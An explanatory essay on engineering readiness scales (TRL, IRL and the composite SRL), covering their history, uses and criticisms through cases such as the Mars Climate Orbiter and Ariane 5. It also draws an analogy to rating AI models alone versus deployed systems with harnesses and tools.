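# Component readiness and system readiness in engineering maturity scales and AI models

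## Readiness levels and the difference between a part and a system

Engineers who build spacecraft, weapons and other complicated machines usually rate the maturity of the parts before they commit money to the whole. The best-known rating is the technology readiness level (TRL), which scores a single technology from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for successful operation. Good ratings for the parts do not guarantee that the machine will work. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 partly because two technologies that engineers had evaluated separately used different units, one metric and the other English (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009, *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*).

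A similar question comes up with AI. A developer can test a language model by itself, by asking it questions and checking its answers, and then sell a product in which that model opens files, runs programs and tries again after a mistake. Because the test covers only the model, customers may find that the product performs better or worse than the result suggests.

### Where the scale came from

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up the first version of the scale in 1974. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, it had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s. Sadin and colleagues wanted researchers, research managers and flight programme managers to agree on how mature a technology was, according to *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018). These groups have different reasons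 for optimism. Nearly fifty years after Sadin's scale, *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) still listed as problems that technologists overestimate readiness and that flight projects avoid risk too much.

The nine definitions in general use go back to *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a short white paper by a NASA manager. The table below paraphrases them alongside the history of a real technology, terrain relative navigation, using dates from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Beauchamp and Frerking's institution. Terrain relative navigation lets a spacecraft find its position during a landing by comparing its camera images with pictures taken earlier from orbit.

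| TRL | What someone must have shown | Terrain relative navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles, observed and reported | 1989: a Mars mission study explores pinpoint landing |
| 2 | A concept or application, still speculative | 2004: engineers formulate the concept and its benefits |
| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and experiment | 2005: studies match descent images to orbital images |
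| 4 | Pieces working together in a laboratory | 2007: engineers run the algorithms afterwards on data from a sounding rocket |
| 5 | A component or rough assembly working in a relevant environment | 2013: a real-time version on prototype hardware meets its speed requirement |
| 6 | A prototype system or subsystem working in a relevant environment | 2015: the prototype works in real time on a helicopter |
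| 7 | A system prototype working in space | 2015: the prototype helps a rocket make two pinpoint landings |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by test | 2020: the flight version completes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system, proven on a mission | 2021: a rover uses it to land on Mars |

### What levels 3, 6 and 9 require

Active research and development begins at level 3. Mankins asks for both analysis that predicts the idea should work and laboratory studies that physically confirm the prediction. The components do not have to work together yet. In 2005 the landing researchers could show that a computer might recognise Martian landmarks from descent pictures, but a working real-time unit was still eight years away.

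For level 6, engineers must demonstrate a representative prototype in a "relevant environment". The prototype must go well beyond a set of parts wired together on a bench. Beauchamp and Frerking define a relevant environment as the portion of the operating conditions that stresses the new element, so a helicopter flying over varied ground could stand in for a descent to Mars. Some technologies can only be demonstrated in space. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on the combination of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature.

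A technology can reach level 9 only through use on a real mission, and even thorough ground tests are not enough. Mankins includes the last round of bug fixing in this level, including small repairs in the first thirty days or so after launch.

The definitions leave some room for disagreement. JPL rates terrain relative navigation at level 7 based on rocket landings on Earth, but Mankins's text requires a level 7 demonstration to take place in space. Later versions specify an "operational environment" instead, so assessors must decide how closely a test has to resemble the mission.

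### How US defence took it up

The scale spread through US defence after an audit published in July 1999 by the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* covered 23 technologies from six commercial firms and five weapon programmes. The auditors asked managers how mature each technology had been when it entered product development, and compared the answers with what happened next.

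The Comanche helicopter programme started with key technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101 per cent and its schedule by 120 per cent. An anti-armour munition started with its technologies at levels 2 and 3, and its costs grew by 88 per cent and its schedule by 62 per cent. Ford, by contrast, waited until adaptive cruise control and voice controls reached level 8 before including them in a new Jaguar, and GAO recorded no cost growth or delay. GAO recommended that the Defense Department adopt TRLs or a similar method throughout, and that key technologies reach roughly level 7 before the department commits to developing a weapon.

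This suggests that immaturity causes overruns but doesn't prove it. The managers gave their ratings in hindsight, and GAO chose the commercial firms because they were already known for developing products well. GAO acknowledged that changes in scope, funding and pace had also hurt the Comanche.

Sauser and colleagues report that the Department of Defense began using TRLs in 1999, while its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) dates the formal endorsement to 2001. The two dates are compatible, since the Air Force Research Laboratory was already using the scale at the time of the audit. A statute cited in the guidebook now bars a major weapon programme from passing Milestone B, a formal decision point in its development, until an official certifies that the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment.

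### What a TRL describes

A technology readiness level (TRL) describes the performance history of a system, subsystem or component, according to NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix on assessing technology for new projects. It records what engineers have demonstrated and under what conditions, but does not estimate how hard the next level will be to reach.

GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) tells assessors to rate "critical technologies" rather than every part. These are technologies that are new, or that a project uses in a new way, and that the larger system needs to meet its requirements. They may be hardware, software or processes. Each higher readiness level requires greater fidelity in the technology's form, its integration with other parts and the test environment.

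Since the rating reflects a unit's history in particular conditions, it does not automatically carry over to a new use. A unit may have flown for years and still count as unproven in a new design. In that case, NASA has assessors lower its rating from level 9 to level 5, at least at first. They may raise it to 6 or 7 if the new use turns out to closely resemble the old one. Beauchamp and Frerking give the example of equipment qualified for Earth orbit, which may not be ready for the surface of Mars.

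The TRL definitions refer to components up to level 5 and to systems or subsystems from level 6. Under Beauchamp and Frerking's rule, a component that engineers have tested only by itself can reach level 5 at most. A whole system reaches level 6 if it passes a test as a system. It can also reach level 6 without that test if every new part is at level 5 against the system's requirements, all the interfaces are standard engineering, and analysis predicts no emergent performance, meaning behaviour that appears only once the parts run together. This second route is only as reliable as the analysis, which can miss unexpected behaviour at the interfaces.

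Under NASA's appendix, a unit whose parts have not yet been integrated gets a lower TRL than the parts have individually. How much lower depends on the complexity of the integration, which senior engineers must judge together. Sauser and colleagues argue that TRLs were never meant to deal with integration, and use separate integration readiness levels (IRLs) for the connections and a system readiness level (SRL) for the whole. Related scales cover manufacturing, logistics, and the fit between a technology and its human users. The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced a standard for the last of these.

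### An order without distances

Bakke and Haskins point out that the TRL scale is ordinal, meaning its numbers give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. People are still tempted to add and average TRLs because they look like ordinary numbers.

Finishing places in a race work the same way. Suppose four runners finish in 30, 31, 32 and 50 minutes. A team of the first and fourth runners has an average place of 2.5, and so does a team of the second and third, but the first team's total time is 80 minutes and the second's is 63. Averaging the places hides this difference because it treats the gaps between them as equal, when the gap between third and fourth is 18 minutes and the others are one minute each.

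Bakke and Haskins work through a comparable case with TRLs. They compare six technologies that are all at level 6 with six at levels 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8, so both sets average 6. They then replace each level with a weight from Conrow, who had estimated the size of each step from the resources it consumes. The weighted average is about 2.7 for the uniform set and 3.4 for the mixed one. By this measure the mixed set is more mature, although a study by Dubos and colleagues had found that mixed sets carry a greater risk of delay. Bakke and Haskins suggest this could mean either that projects should bring every technology close to level 7 or that the scale is a poor basis for calculation.

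NASA gives a system the lowest TRL among its elements. That avoids this difficulty, because finding the lowest level requires only that the levels be ranked. But a system with one element at level 3 gets the same rating whether that element needs a few simple tests or years of research.

### Models, harnesses and deployed systems

Software has not fit easily on the scale. The Defense Department publishes separate TRL definitions for it, but Beauchamp and Frerking report that NASA removed software from its guideline because software engineers did not use the levels as a standard. Mankins mentioned AI once, in 1995, when he gave a new artificial intelligence tool operating in mission control at the Johnson Space Center as an example of level 9. The tool qualifies for that level partly because of where it operates.

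A language model is a trained network that takes text as input and returns text as output. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. If an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, a programmer might paste the function that looks responsible into a model, describe the fault and ask for a fix. The model returns a revised function. Nobody has run the new code, and if the real error is in another file, the model could not have found it. This is close to using the bare model, a model with as little around it as possible.

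Now the programmer puts the same model in a harness. This is the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and decides when to stop; many writers call it a scaffold. A tool is a program that the model can use by writing a request in an agreed form. In this case there are two, a file reader and a test runner. The work then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a request for the file that handles payments, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the next prompt.
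2. The model writes a change. The harness puts it into a copy of the shop's code and starts the test runner.
3. Two tests fail, so the harness returns the error messages to the model, which writes another change.
4. The harness stops when the tests pass or when the permitted number of attempts runs out.

The weights are identical in both arrangements. If the second attempt to fix the bug succeeds where the first failed, the improvement came from the extra file, the error messages and the chance to try again. A badly built harness can also cause a failure, for example by cutting off a long file before the relevant line.

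The deployed system is broader still. It includes the model, its harness, tools and permissions, and the people who use it in practice. The shop might let the model read its code but require a programmer to approve every change to the live site. Testing the model alone would not show how well that arrangement catches mistakes. In some products, the line between model and system is less clear than in this example, and people disagree about where to draw it.

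Where the line between part and system falls affects AGI level schemes, which use named levels meant to show how far AI has come towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Anyone who assigns an AI a level has to decide whether the level applies to the model alone or to the model together with its harness and tools.

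## Integration readiness: rating the connection between two parts

An integration readiness level (IRL) rates how far engineers have proven the connection between two technologies. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed the scale in *Determining System Interoperability using an Integration Readiness Level* (2006). They kept TRLs, which they considered a quick and accurate way to assess single components, and added a second rating for the connections between them.

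Sauser and colleagues draw part of their argument from management research. In 1990 Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark distinguished component knowledge from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the components fit together. An engineer may understand a pump and a valve but not know that closing the valve quickly sends a pressure wave back into the pump. Sauser and colleagues take from Henderson and Clark the lesson that systems often fail because people study the technologies and overlook the links between them. Since a TRL describes component knowledge, they wanted a matching measure of architectural knowledge. This stretches the original a little, because Henderson and Clark were mainly explaining why established firms fail when someone rearranges a product's existing parts, not why systems fail.

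Others had already tried to measure integration. In 2002 Mankins proposed an index for ranking competing advanced systems, but the Stevens group thought it did not deal adequately with integration. By 2005 the UK Ministry of Defence, worried about fitting new technologies into its systems, had developed a set of measures that included an integration maturity level. Ryan Gove, who wrote a master's thesis on the subject at Stevens, and his colleagues then listed requirements for a better measure. For instance, it had to deal specifically with integration and work for new systems as well as for technologies added to old ones. They checked Mankins's index, two other published measures and their own first version against the list. None met every requirement, so they revised their scale until it did. The revised scale therefore meets its designers' requirements, but this comparison could not show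 whether it predicts problems.

### From seven levels to nine

The 2006 scale had seven levels. *Integration Readiness levels Evaluation and Systems Architecture* (Jesus and Chagas, 2018) traces them to the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, a standard description of computer networks in seven layers. The lowest OSI layer covers the physical connection, such as a cable, and the highest serves the programs that use the network. The IRL scale similarly starts with a physical connection and progresses to information that both sides can use. It originally ended with tests that the link met its requirements. Gove's revision added levels 8 and 9, for demonstration in the system's environment and success in operation, to match the top of the TRL scale.

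The definitions are short, so assessors need to know what evidence to look for. *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009) lists possible evidence for each level and reports how important 33 experts from government and industry considered each item. Experts could mark an item as critical if they thought the level couldn't be assessed without it. The right-hand column below gives the item most often marked critical at each level.

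| IRL | What someone must show | Evidence most often marked critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A medium for the connection | A list of the main technologies to connect (58%) |
| 2 | A way for the parts to influence each other over that medium | Documented inputs and outputs (52%) |
| 3 | A common language, so that the parts exchange data they can interpret | High-level diagrams of the interfaces (48%) |
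| 4 | A check that the data received are the data sent | A rigorous process for inspecting requirements (27%) |
| 5 | Control, so that one or more of the parts can start, manage and end the connection | A draft specification of the interface requirements (39%) |
| 6 | Agreement on what to exchange, with labelled units and translation between data formats | Tests that the functions inside each module work together (48%) |
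| 7 | A link that meets its requirements, such as performance and reliability | A successful end-to-end demonstration (61%) |
| 8 | A demonstration of the whole system in its environment | Proof that the integrated systems meet overall requirements in operational conditions (85%) |
| 9 | Successful use in real operations | Proof that the full system is effective in operational conditions (82%) |

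The experts agreed most about the top of the scale and least about levels 4 and 5, where no item reached 40 per cent. Sauser and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the variety of projects at that stage. A team with an untested design needs more risk analysis and simulation than one repeating a familiar design. They also acknowledge that the experts rated a fixed list and could not suggest other evidence or move an item to a different level, and that the answers may have depended on whether the experts had mostly integrated software or hardware.

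The same paper groups the levels into three stages: semantic (1 to 3), syntactic (4 to 7) and pragmatic (8 and 9). The names can mislead because semantics usually concerns meaning, and a number's meaning depends on its unit, but the requirement to label numbers with units comes at level 6, in the syntactic stage.

### Readable data and checked data

Sauser and colleagues write that many failed integrations never get past level 3, because people assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information. They give no count, so this is a judgement from experience.

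Suppose a temperature sensor sends the reading 21.5 to a heating controller. At level 3, the controller can interpret the message as a temperature. If electrical noise changes the reading to 71.5, the controller still interprets it as a temperature and turns off the heating in a cold room. To reach level 4, the engineers need a way to detect such changes. The sensor could send a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, with each reading. The controller repeats the calculation and, if the result does not match the checksum, asks for the reading again.

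The faulty link looks normal in a quick demonstration because most readings arrive undamaged. Such faults also go unnoticed when time and money are short. In the 2009 survey paper, Sauser and colleagues complain that projects often skip or shorten interface mapping at level 3, and that many programmes compress the end-to-end tests at level 7 to stay on schedule.

Even a perfect check at level 4 only compares what arrived with what left. If the sensor measures in Fahrenheit and the controller expects Celsius, every message will pass.

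### The Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error

The mix of metric and English units in the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigation system was a fault of this kind. A thruster push of 100 pound-force seconds equals about 445 newton-seconds. If one program writes "100" and the next reads it as newton-seconds, the second program's value for the push is less than a quarter of the correct one.

The link passes the lower levels of the IRL scale. It had a medium and a way to send signals (levels 1 and 2), and the receiving software could interpret the numbers (level 3). A level 4 check would have confirmed that the number received was the number sent. Level 5 covers starting, managing and ending the exchange, and does not involve units. The error appears only at level 6, where both sides must specify what the information is and label its units.

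Sauser and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2006, when they rated the link at IRL 5 and the technologies on either side at TRL 8 and 9. The link's rating was partly guesswork because they did not have the details of the data transfer. They reasoned that the link must have reached level 3 and could not have reached level 6, and for simplicity they assumed it had reached levels 4 and 5. They also asked 30 experts to judge the maturity of various combinations of ratings, and inferred from about ten replies that the navigation system still belonged in development. They claim only that an attempt to raise the IRL might have led engineers to the bug that caused the accident.

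The 2009 list of evidence makes even that less certain. It puts "data engineering units are identified and documented" under level 3 instead of level 6. Only two of the 33 experts marked this item as critical. Another 15 called it essential, meaning that assessors could rate the level without it but with only low to medium confidence. The other 16 ranked it lower or considered it irrelevant, so ten years after NASA lost the orbiter, nearly half of these experienced engineers and managers thought an assessor could rate a link at level 3 quite confidently without written units.

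### Ariane 5, Hubble and the limits of hindsight

Gove and colleagues also applied the scale to the failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket and to two Hubble Space Telescope cases. According to Sauser and colleagues, the earlier integration measures would not have identified the root causes, whereas the IRL showed immature links and specific areas that needed attention.

The European Space Agency lost an Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movements in space (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996). FlightGlobal's *What went wrong* reports that these were reused from Ariane 4 to save money, and that nobody tested the real units for the new flight. According to BTW Media's summary of the board's findings, the software tried to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal motion as a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded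 the maximum of 32,767. Both units hit the same error and shut down about one data cycle apart. The calculation was part of an alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off, and the specification for the units had left out Ariane 5's trajectory.

The inertial units had been suitable for Ariane 4, and the trouble came from putting them into a different rocket. The IRL evidence list covers this fairly well, since level 7 includes an end-to-end demonstration and separate tests of each interface under stressed and abnormal conditions. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* similarly calls for a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, fed with realistic data, and for closed-loop tests of the complete system, in which the equipment responds to the results of its own actions.

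However, a strict TRL assessment might also have revealed the risk, because NASA's rule for reused equipment lowers a proven unit's rating when engineers put it into a new design.

People also disagree about what kind of failure this was. NASA launch services slides list Ariane 5 among notable failures of software integration, while Furniss, reporting on the inquiry, mentions "specification and design errors" in the software. Slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering, INCOSE (2019), list 23 famous failures for a class on integration, including Ariane 5, Hubble and the Mars Climate Orbiter alongside the Titanic and New Coke. The original analysis of those cases was about whether people did a good job of developing the requirements and of verifying and validating the product. An analyst looking for integration problems can find them in accidents that others have already explained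 differently.

Hubble's best-known fault began with a mistake in the specification of a test fixture. SEBoK's *Hubble Space Telescope*, a case study in an online guide to systems engineering, estimates that the mistake would have cost $1,000 to fix during design. An end-to-end test on the ground could have caught it for $10 million, and the repair in orbit cost $1 billion. The original mistake was in how one part was made, though the missing end-to-end test makes the fault look like an integration failure.

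The retrospective tests show that the IRL scale can record faults that component ratings leave out. They cannot show that it would have prevented the accidents, because the people assigning the levels already knew what had gone wrong. The cases were also all known for their problems, so a scale that rated every link low would have done just as well on them, though it would be useless in practice. To test the scale properly, researchers would need to rate links before the outcome is known and include projects that later succeed. GAO's 1999 study was also done in hindsight, but it did compare troubled weapons with products that went smoothly.

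### Whether TRLs already cover the connections

A separate rating for the links between parts may look redundant, because the systems and subsystems that engineers rate at TRL 6 and above can hardly pass their tests if their parts do not work together. GAO's 2020 assessment guide reports that many experts believe TRLs already capture the integration of critical technologies. Paul Gaffney, a retired vice admiral, raised this passage at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024), and asked why the government should not simply modify its TRL guidance. The IRL definitions also include some overlap with TRLs. A technology must be part of a working system before it can reach TRL 9, and a link cannot reach IRL 9 unless the technologies it joins have reached TRL 9.

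Whether a high TRL covers the links between parts depends on what the assessors rated. If they rate a complete navigation system and test it as a whole, it does. If they rate the parts separately, as the Stevens group did with the orbiter, the parts can score 8 and 9 even when there is a serious fault between them. Robert Larino, a Defense Department official, told the workshop that technology assessments focus on new technologies, whereas an integration assessment has to consider all of a system's components. A technology assessment could therefore easily miss an untested link between two old, reliable parts.

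Engineers can start on IRL 1 as soon as they know which technologies they need to connect, but they can give a whole system a high TRL only once they have something close to a whole system to test. Michael Drews of Lockheed Martin recommended bringing components together early to test their interfaces, even when their TRLs are low. When a test of the whole system fails, a list of IRLs may help engineers decide which link to examine first.

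People who use TRLs seem to notice this gap. Jesus and Chagas describe a 2016 survey in which practitioners from several industries ranked 15 problems with the scale by priority. The top four all concerned complex systems and included integration between technologies and the maturity of interfaces.

Jimenez and Mavris made a different objection in 2014. They argued that the IRL was too specific to managing data, because it originated in the OSI model, and that engineers should use TRLs alone. Levels 4 to 6 are hard to apply to a fuel tank bracket, for example, because the bracket has no data to check or translate. Jesus and Chagas reply that later versions have dealt with this criticism, and slides from INCOSE (2018) describe an evidence-based IRL consistent with the foundation of NASA's scale.

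On balance, the objection is strongest against using IRLs as a final check. A team that has tested its complete system in realistic conditions has little to learn from rating each link afterwards. IRLs can add more during development, especially when a project relies on parts that were rated elsewhere. But there are other options. Steven Hirshorn, a chief engineer at NASA, told the workshop that the agency tracks integration with interface control documents, which help engineers see which requirements they have verified and how much work remains. It combines these with integration reviews and rigorous tests.

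### Official use

The Army requested the April 2024 workshop to find out whether IRLs could help it bring new technology into service faster. It did not formally use IRLs, and Matthew Willis, who spoke for the sponsoring office, said there were no plans to put them into contracts because the Army did not yet understand them well enough. Hirshorn said that 41 readiness and maturity scales were in use and that the real number could be ten times higher. Only the TRL appeared in NASA policy, although some groups at the agency used IRLs.

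Companies and researchers have used or adapted the scale without such a mandate. Boeing's former head of programme management said it had helped the company find and solve problems at key interfaces early. Lockheed Martin used it informally. *Application of Integration Readiness Level in Assessing Technology Integration Risks* (2024), a paper from a 2013 symposium, describes a new IRL rating for technologies going into a military vehicle. In Finland, Pirinen studied how organisations could use IRLs to validate shared information services (*Towards Common Information Sharing*). Jesus and Chagas mention versions for oil and gas exploration.

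System readiness levels (SRLs), which the Stevens group calculates from TRLs and IRLs, had no firmer official status in the United States. The UK Ministry of Defence had its own scale under the same name, with nine stages from user requirements to delivery into service. At the workshop, Larino said the Defense Department was preparing guidance on "operational readiness levels", a broader framework that would cover technical maturity, integration and the risk from insufficient testing.

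The status of integration readiness since then is less clear. *Mastering Systems Integration; Readiness Levels* (Muller, 2025), a set of teaching slides from August 2025, still presents it alongside technology readiness. This suggests continuing interest among engineers but is weak evidence about official adoption in 2025 or 2026.

### Shared vocabulary or another gate

The National Academies recorded individual opinions and did not seek a consensus, but several themes recurred. Many participants liked IRLs as a common vocabulary. A programme manager and a supplier who both call a link "integrated" may mean different things, and defined levels could expose the difference. Some participants found the current definitions too vague even for this, or thought they overlapped with TRLs.

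Participants were more worried about making the levels compulsory. James Thomsen, a member of the planning committee, described TRLs as an "up-down vote" on whether a defence purchase goes ahead, with money and careers depending on the result. Several others feared that IRLs would become another gate of this kind and slow projects down. Some thought introducing them could take five years or more. Richard Overstreet, who develops atomic clocks at the company Microchip, saw some value for the people funding a project but thought the paperwork would take time that engineers could spend on the work. Brian Sauser, asked about cost, said it should be minimal if assessors rely on documents engineers already produce.

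Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and others pointed out that IRLs do not cover people, training or tactics. For example, James Trebes, a former Defense Department official, said on the panel on laser and other directed energy weapons that soldiers had little confidence in these weapons and that only operational demonstrations would change this. A high IRL for the link between a laser and its fire control system would not reveal that lack of confidence.

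The panel on artificial intelligence was the most sceptical of the current levels. Scott Fisher, whose team led integration for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, said that generic IRLs "do not help at all" with AI systems. He wanted separate sets of levels for particular kinds of AI work, and a measure of how well a system integrates with other people's code. Captain Xavier Lugo, who commanded the Defense Department's generative AI task force, said that "an 8 in hardware doesn't mean the same in AI". Both still thought the levels could help people think or talk about integration.

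Lugo also said it was hard to define "good enough" for an AI system. Levels 3 to 6 could establish that a model's answer reaches the next program undamaged and in the right format and units, but the answer might still be wrong. Level 7 requires reliability, but each project decides how often the answers must be right and on which tasks. Even then, the rating may not last. Pinelis asked what happens to an IRL when engineers keep updating a system after it enters service, and Sauser answered that the measurements would have to be as dynamic as the systems' environments.

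## System readiness: one number for the whole, and why it is disputed

Rating every connection describes a system more fully but gives engineers many more numbers to read. Twenty technologies have 20 TRLs and, if each one connects to all the others, 190 IRLs. The system readiness level (SRL) combines these ratings into a single number between 0 and 1. The Stevens group proposed the idea in 2006. According to Sauser's *System Maturity and Architecture Assessment Methods, Processes, and Tools* (2012), the group began developing it a year later with the US Navy and the contractor Northrop Grumman, who wanted a robust, repeatable scale for many kinds of system. The calculation is short, but engineers have argued for years about whether the result means anything.

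### The calculation

Sauser and colleagues calculate the SRL as follows:

1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that the top level becomes 1.
2. Choose a technology. For each of its connections, multiply the IRL of the connection by the TRL of the technology at the other end.
3. Add these products together, along with the technology's own TRL. The formula treats this as a connection to itself at the top level.
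4. Divide the total by the number of connections, including the one to itself. The result is the technology's own score.
5. Repeat this for every technology and average the scores.

For technology i in a system of n technologies, with kᵢ connections, the score is

SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + … + IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ) / kᵢ

and the composite SRL is the average of SRL₁ to SRLₙ. Engineers usually write the sums as a matrix multiplication. The IRLs form a square table with a row and a column for each technology, and the TRLs form a single column.

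*Evaluating Complex System Development Maturity* (Michaud, Gentile and colleagues, 2008) works through a system of three technologies at TRLs 9, 6 and 6. The link between the first and second is at IRL 1, which means engineers have chosen a medium for it and little more. The link between the second and third is at IRL 7, and the first and third do not connect. Dividing these levels by 9 gives TRLs of 1.00, 0.67 and 0.67, and IRLs of 0.11 and 0.78.

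| Technology | Own TRL plus its links | Connections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 + (0.11 × 0.67) = 1.07 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.67 + (0.11 × 1.00) + (0.78 × 0.67) = 1.30 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.67 + (0.78 × 0.67) = 1.19 | 2 | 0.59 |

The average of the three scores is 0.52. The first technology has the highest possible TRL but scores only 0.54, because engineers have hardly begun work on its one link to the rest of the system.

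Sauser and colleagues match ranges of the composite to phases of a defence programme: concept refinement below 0.40, technology development from 0.40 to 0.59, system development and demonstration from 0.60 to 0.79, production from 0.80 to 0.89, and operation and support from 0.90. The three-technology system is therefore in technology development. Production begins well below 1 because engineers cannot test many military and space systems in their real environment until those systems enter service. The group derived the ranges by trying the formula on sample systems and was still checking them in the field in 2009.

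### Links to nothing and links to oneself

The formula needs a value for each pair of technologies that do not connect. The Stevens group first used 9, the rating of a fully proven link, but found that this raised the SRL and gave the IRLs too much weight, so it switched to 0. In the three-technology system, counting the missing link as a 9 would raise the composite from 0.52 to 0.58, the same score the system would get if engineers had built that link and proven it in service. Under the newer rule, a missing link adds nothing to the total and does not count as a connection.

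Sauser and colleagues justify rating each technology's link to itself at 9 by comparing the technology to a person who integrates the parts of their personality into an intact whole. With this rating, a technology's own TRL counts in full towards its score, while the IRLs reduce the contribution of its neighbours' TRLs.

### A naval system with twenty technologies

Sauser and colleagues also apply the formula to a larger system, then under development for a family of US Navy ships, that connects command and control equipment to unmanned vehicles and sensors. They use notional ratings, with TRLs from 6 to 9 and IRLs from 5 to 9, to illustrate the method rather than to record the real system's condition.

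The composite is 0.76, which puts the system in the development and demonstration phase. Technology 11 is at TRL 9 but scores only 0.58, a phase behind the system, because both its links are at IRL 5. Four other technologies are at least a phase ahead, and Sauser and colleagues suggest that a manager could temporarily move money from these to the parts that lag.

The links explain only part of technology 11's low score. The formula also lowers the score because both of its neighbours are at TRL 6. If engineers perfected both links, technology 11 would still score only 0.78, the average of 1.00, 0.67 and 0.67. A manager could easily misread the remaining shortfall as a problem with technology 11 itself.

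Technology 4 connects to six others and scores 0.64. Sauser and colleagues imagine a systems engineer who requires it to reach 0.80 before work on the rest continues. The composite gives all 20 technologies equal weight, on the grounds that they are all critical, so it does not reflect Technology 4's special role.

### What the Navy did with it

The Navy office responsible for the Littoral Combat Ship's mission modules applied the method to them. These modules, packages of equipment for particular jobs, combined existing technologies with new ones. Michaud and colleagues, from the Navy, Northrop Grumman and Stevens, describe how experts drew a diagram of each system, rated its parts and links against checklists, and entered the ratings in a calculator. The experts could then change a rating and immediately see the effect on the SRL.

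The team also scored "operational strings", which contain only the components needed for one function. If one string is ready before the others, the Navy can put that function into service early and add the rest later. The team tested the instructions in a blind trial, in which experts received only a user's guide and the rating criteria, and used the results to improve the process.

One pair of charts shows a software package's composite score rising from 0.39 to 0.46 over six months. Some ratings improve, but the later chart also lists version 1.0 of two programs where the earlier one lists version 2.0. Going back to an older version may have been a sensible way to reduce risk, but a reader who saw only the two scores could not tell how much of the rise came from better engineering and how much from a less ambitious design.

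Michaud and colleagues found that programmes tended to play down integration and so overestimated their maturity. Drawing the architecture early also brought hardware and software experts together for useful discussions. The teams could have had these benefits from the diagram and the individual ratings, without the final multiplication.

### Arithmetic on an order

In October 2010, Kujawski, a systems engineer from the Naval Postgraduate School, told a defence industry conference that the SRL was "worse than useless" and that people should stop using it. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, argued that the formula treats TRLs and IRLs as measured quantities when they are only ordinal. The school's acquisition research programme partly funded this work and had also sponsored the Stevens group's 2009 paper. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique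 of the System Readiness Level*, repeated the criticism in a journal and called the matrix operations on such ratings "meaningless".

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the objection. Each has two technologies joined by a fully proven link. The TRLs are 9 and 3 in system A, and 6 and 5 in system B. With every link at IRL 9, the SRL is the average TRL divided by 9, so A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.61.

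Now suppose the first three TRL levels were numbered ⅓, ⅔ and 1, with levels 4 to 9 unchanged. The nine levels are still in the same order, and neither system has changed. But A's weaker technology now counts as 1 instead of 3, so A's score falls to 0.56 and B moves ahead. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one numbering over the other, so the formula cannot settle which system is readier.

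The rule behind this objection comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who argued in 1946 that sums and averages require a scale with equal steps. The statistician Frederic Lord published a counter-argument in 1953, and social scientists still routinely average answers on five-point questionnaires.

"Meaningless" is also slightly too strong for the SRL. As long as a system keeps the same technologies and connections, raising any rating raises the SRL, however the levels are numbered. So if the SRL rises over a year and no individual rating has fallen, the system has matured. The size of the increase still means little, and if some ratings rise while others fall, even the direction of the change can depend on the numbering. When the SRL is safe to use, a manager could see the same progress in the list of ratings.

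### How an average hides a bad link

Kujawski's second complaint is that an average can hide a weak link, which would be true even if the levels were evenly spaced. In the three-technology system, one of the two links is at level 1, but the composite of 0.52 doesn't show this. Kujawski calls this the "flaw of averages" and warns that a programme could go into production because of a good score and then fail.

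The problem gets worse as systems grow. Suppose a chain has ten technologies, all at TRL 9, and eight of its nine links are at IRL 9, but one in the middle is at IRL 1. The technologies on either side of the weak link each score 0.70 and the other eight score 1.00, so the composite is 0.94. By the Stevens group's table, the system is ready for operation and support, although its two halves barely connect.

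Kujawski compares the SRL to the credit ratings behind the 2008 financial crisis, using a passage from Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short*. A pool of borrowers who all had credit scores of 615 was much less likely to suffer huge losses than a pool with the same average in which half had 550 and half had 680. Bakke and Haskins raise a similar worry about sets of technologies with mixed TRLs.

Sauser and colleagues recommend that managers look at the scores of the individual technologies as well as the composite, and suggest calculating a standard deviation to show how unevenly the system is developing. In the ten-technology chain, the two scores of 0.70 would stand out. This is a fair reply for a careful engineer with the full results, but it is less reassuring when the composite goes to a senior official who has asked for one number.

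### More connections, higher scores

Kujawski also changed the three-technology system by adding a link at IRL 9 between the first and third technologies. The third technology's score rose from 0.59 to 0.73, and the composite rose from 0.52 to 0.58. The third technology's TRL is 6, or 0.67 when divided by 9, so it now scores higher as part of the system than it does alone.

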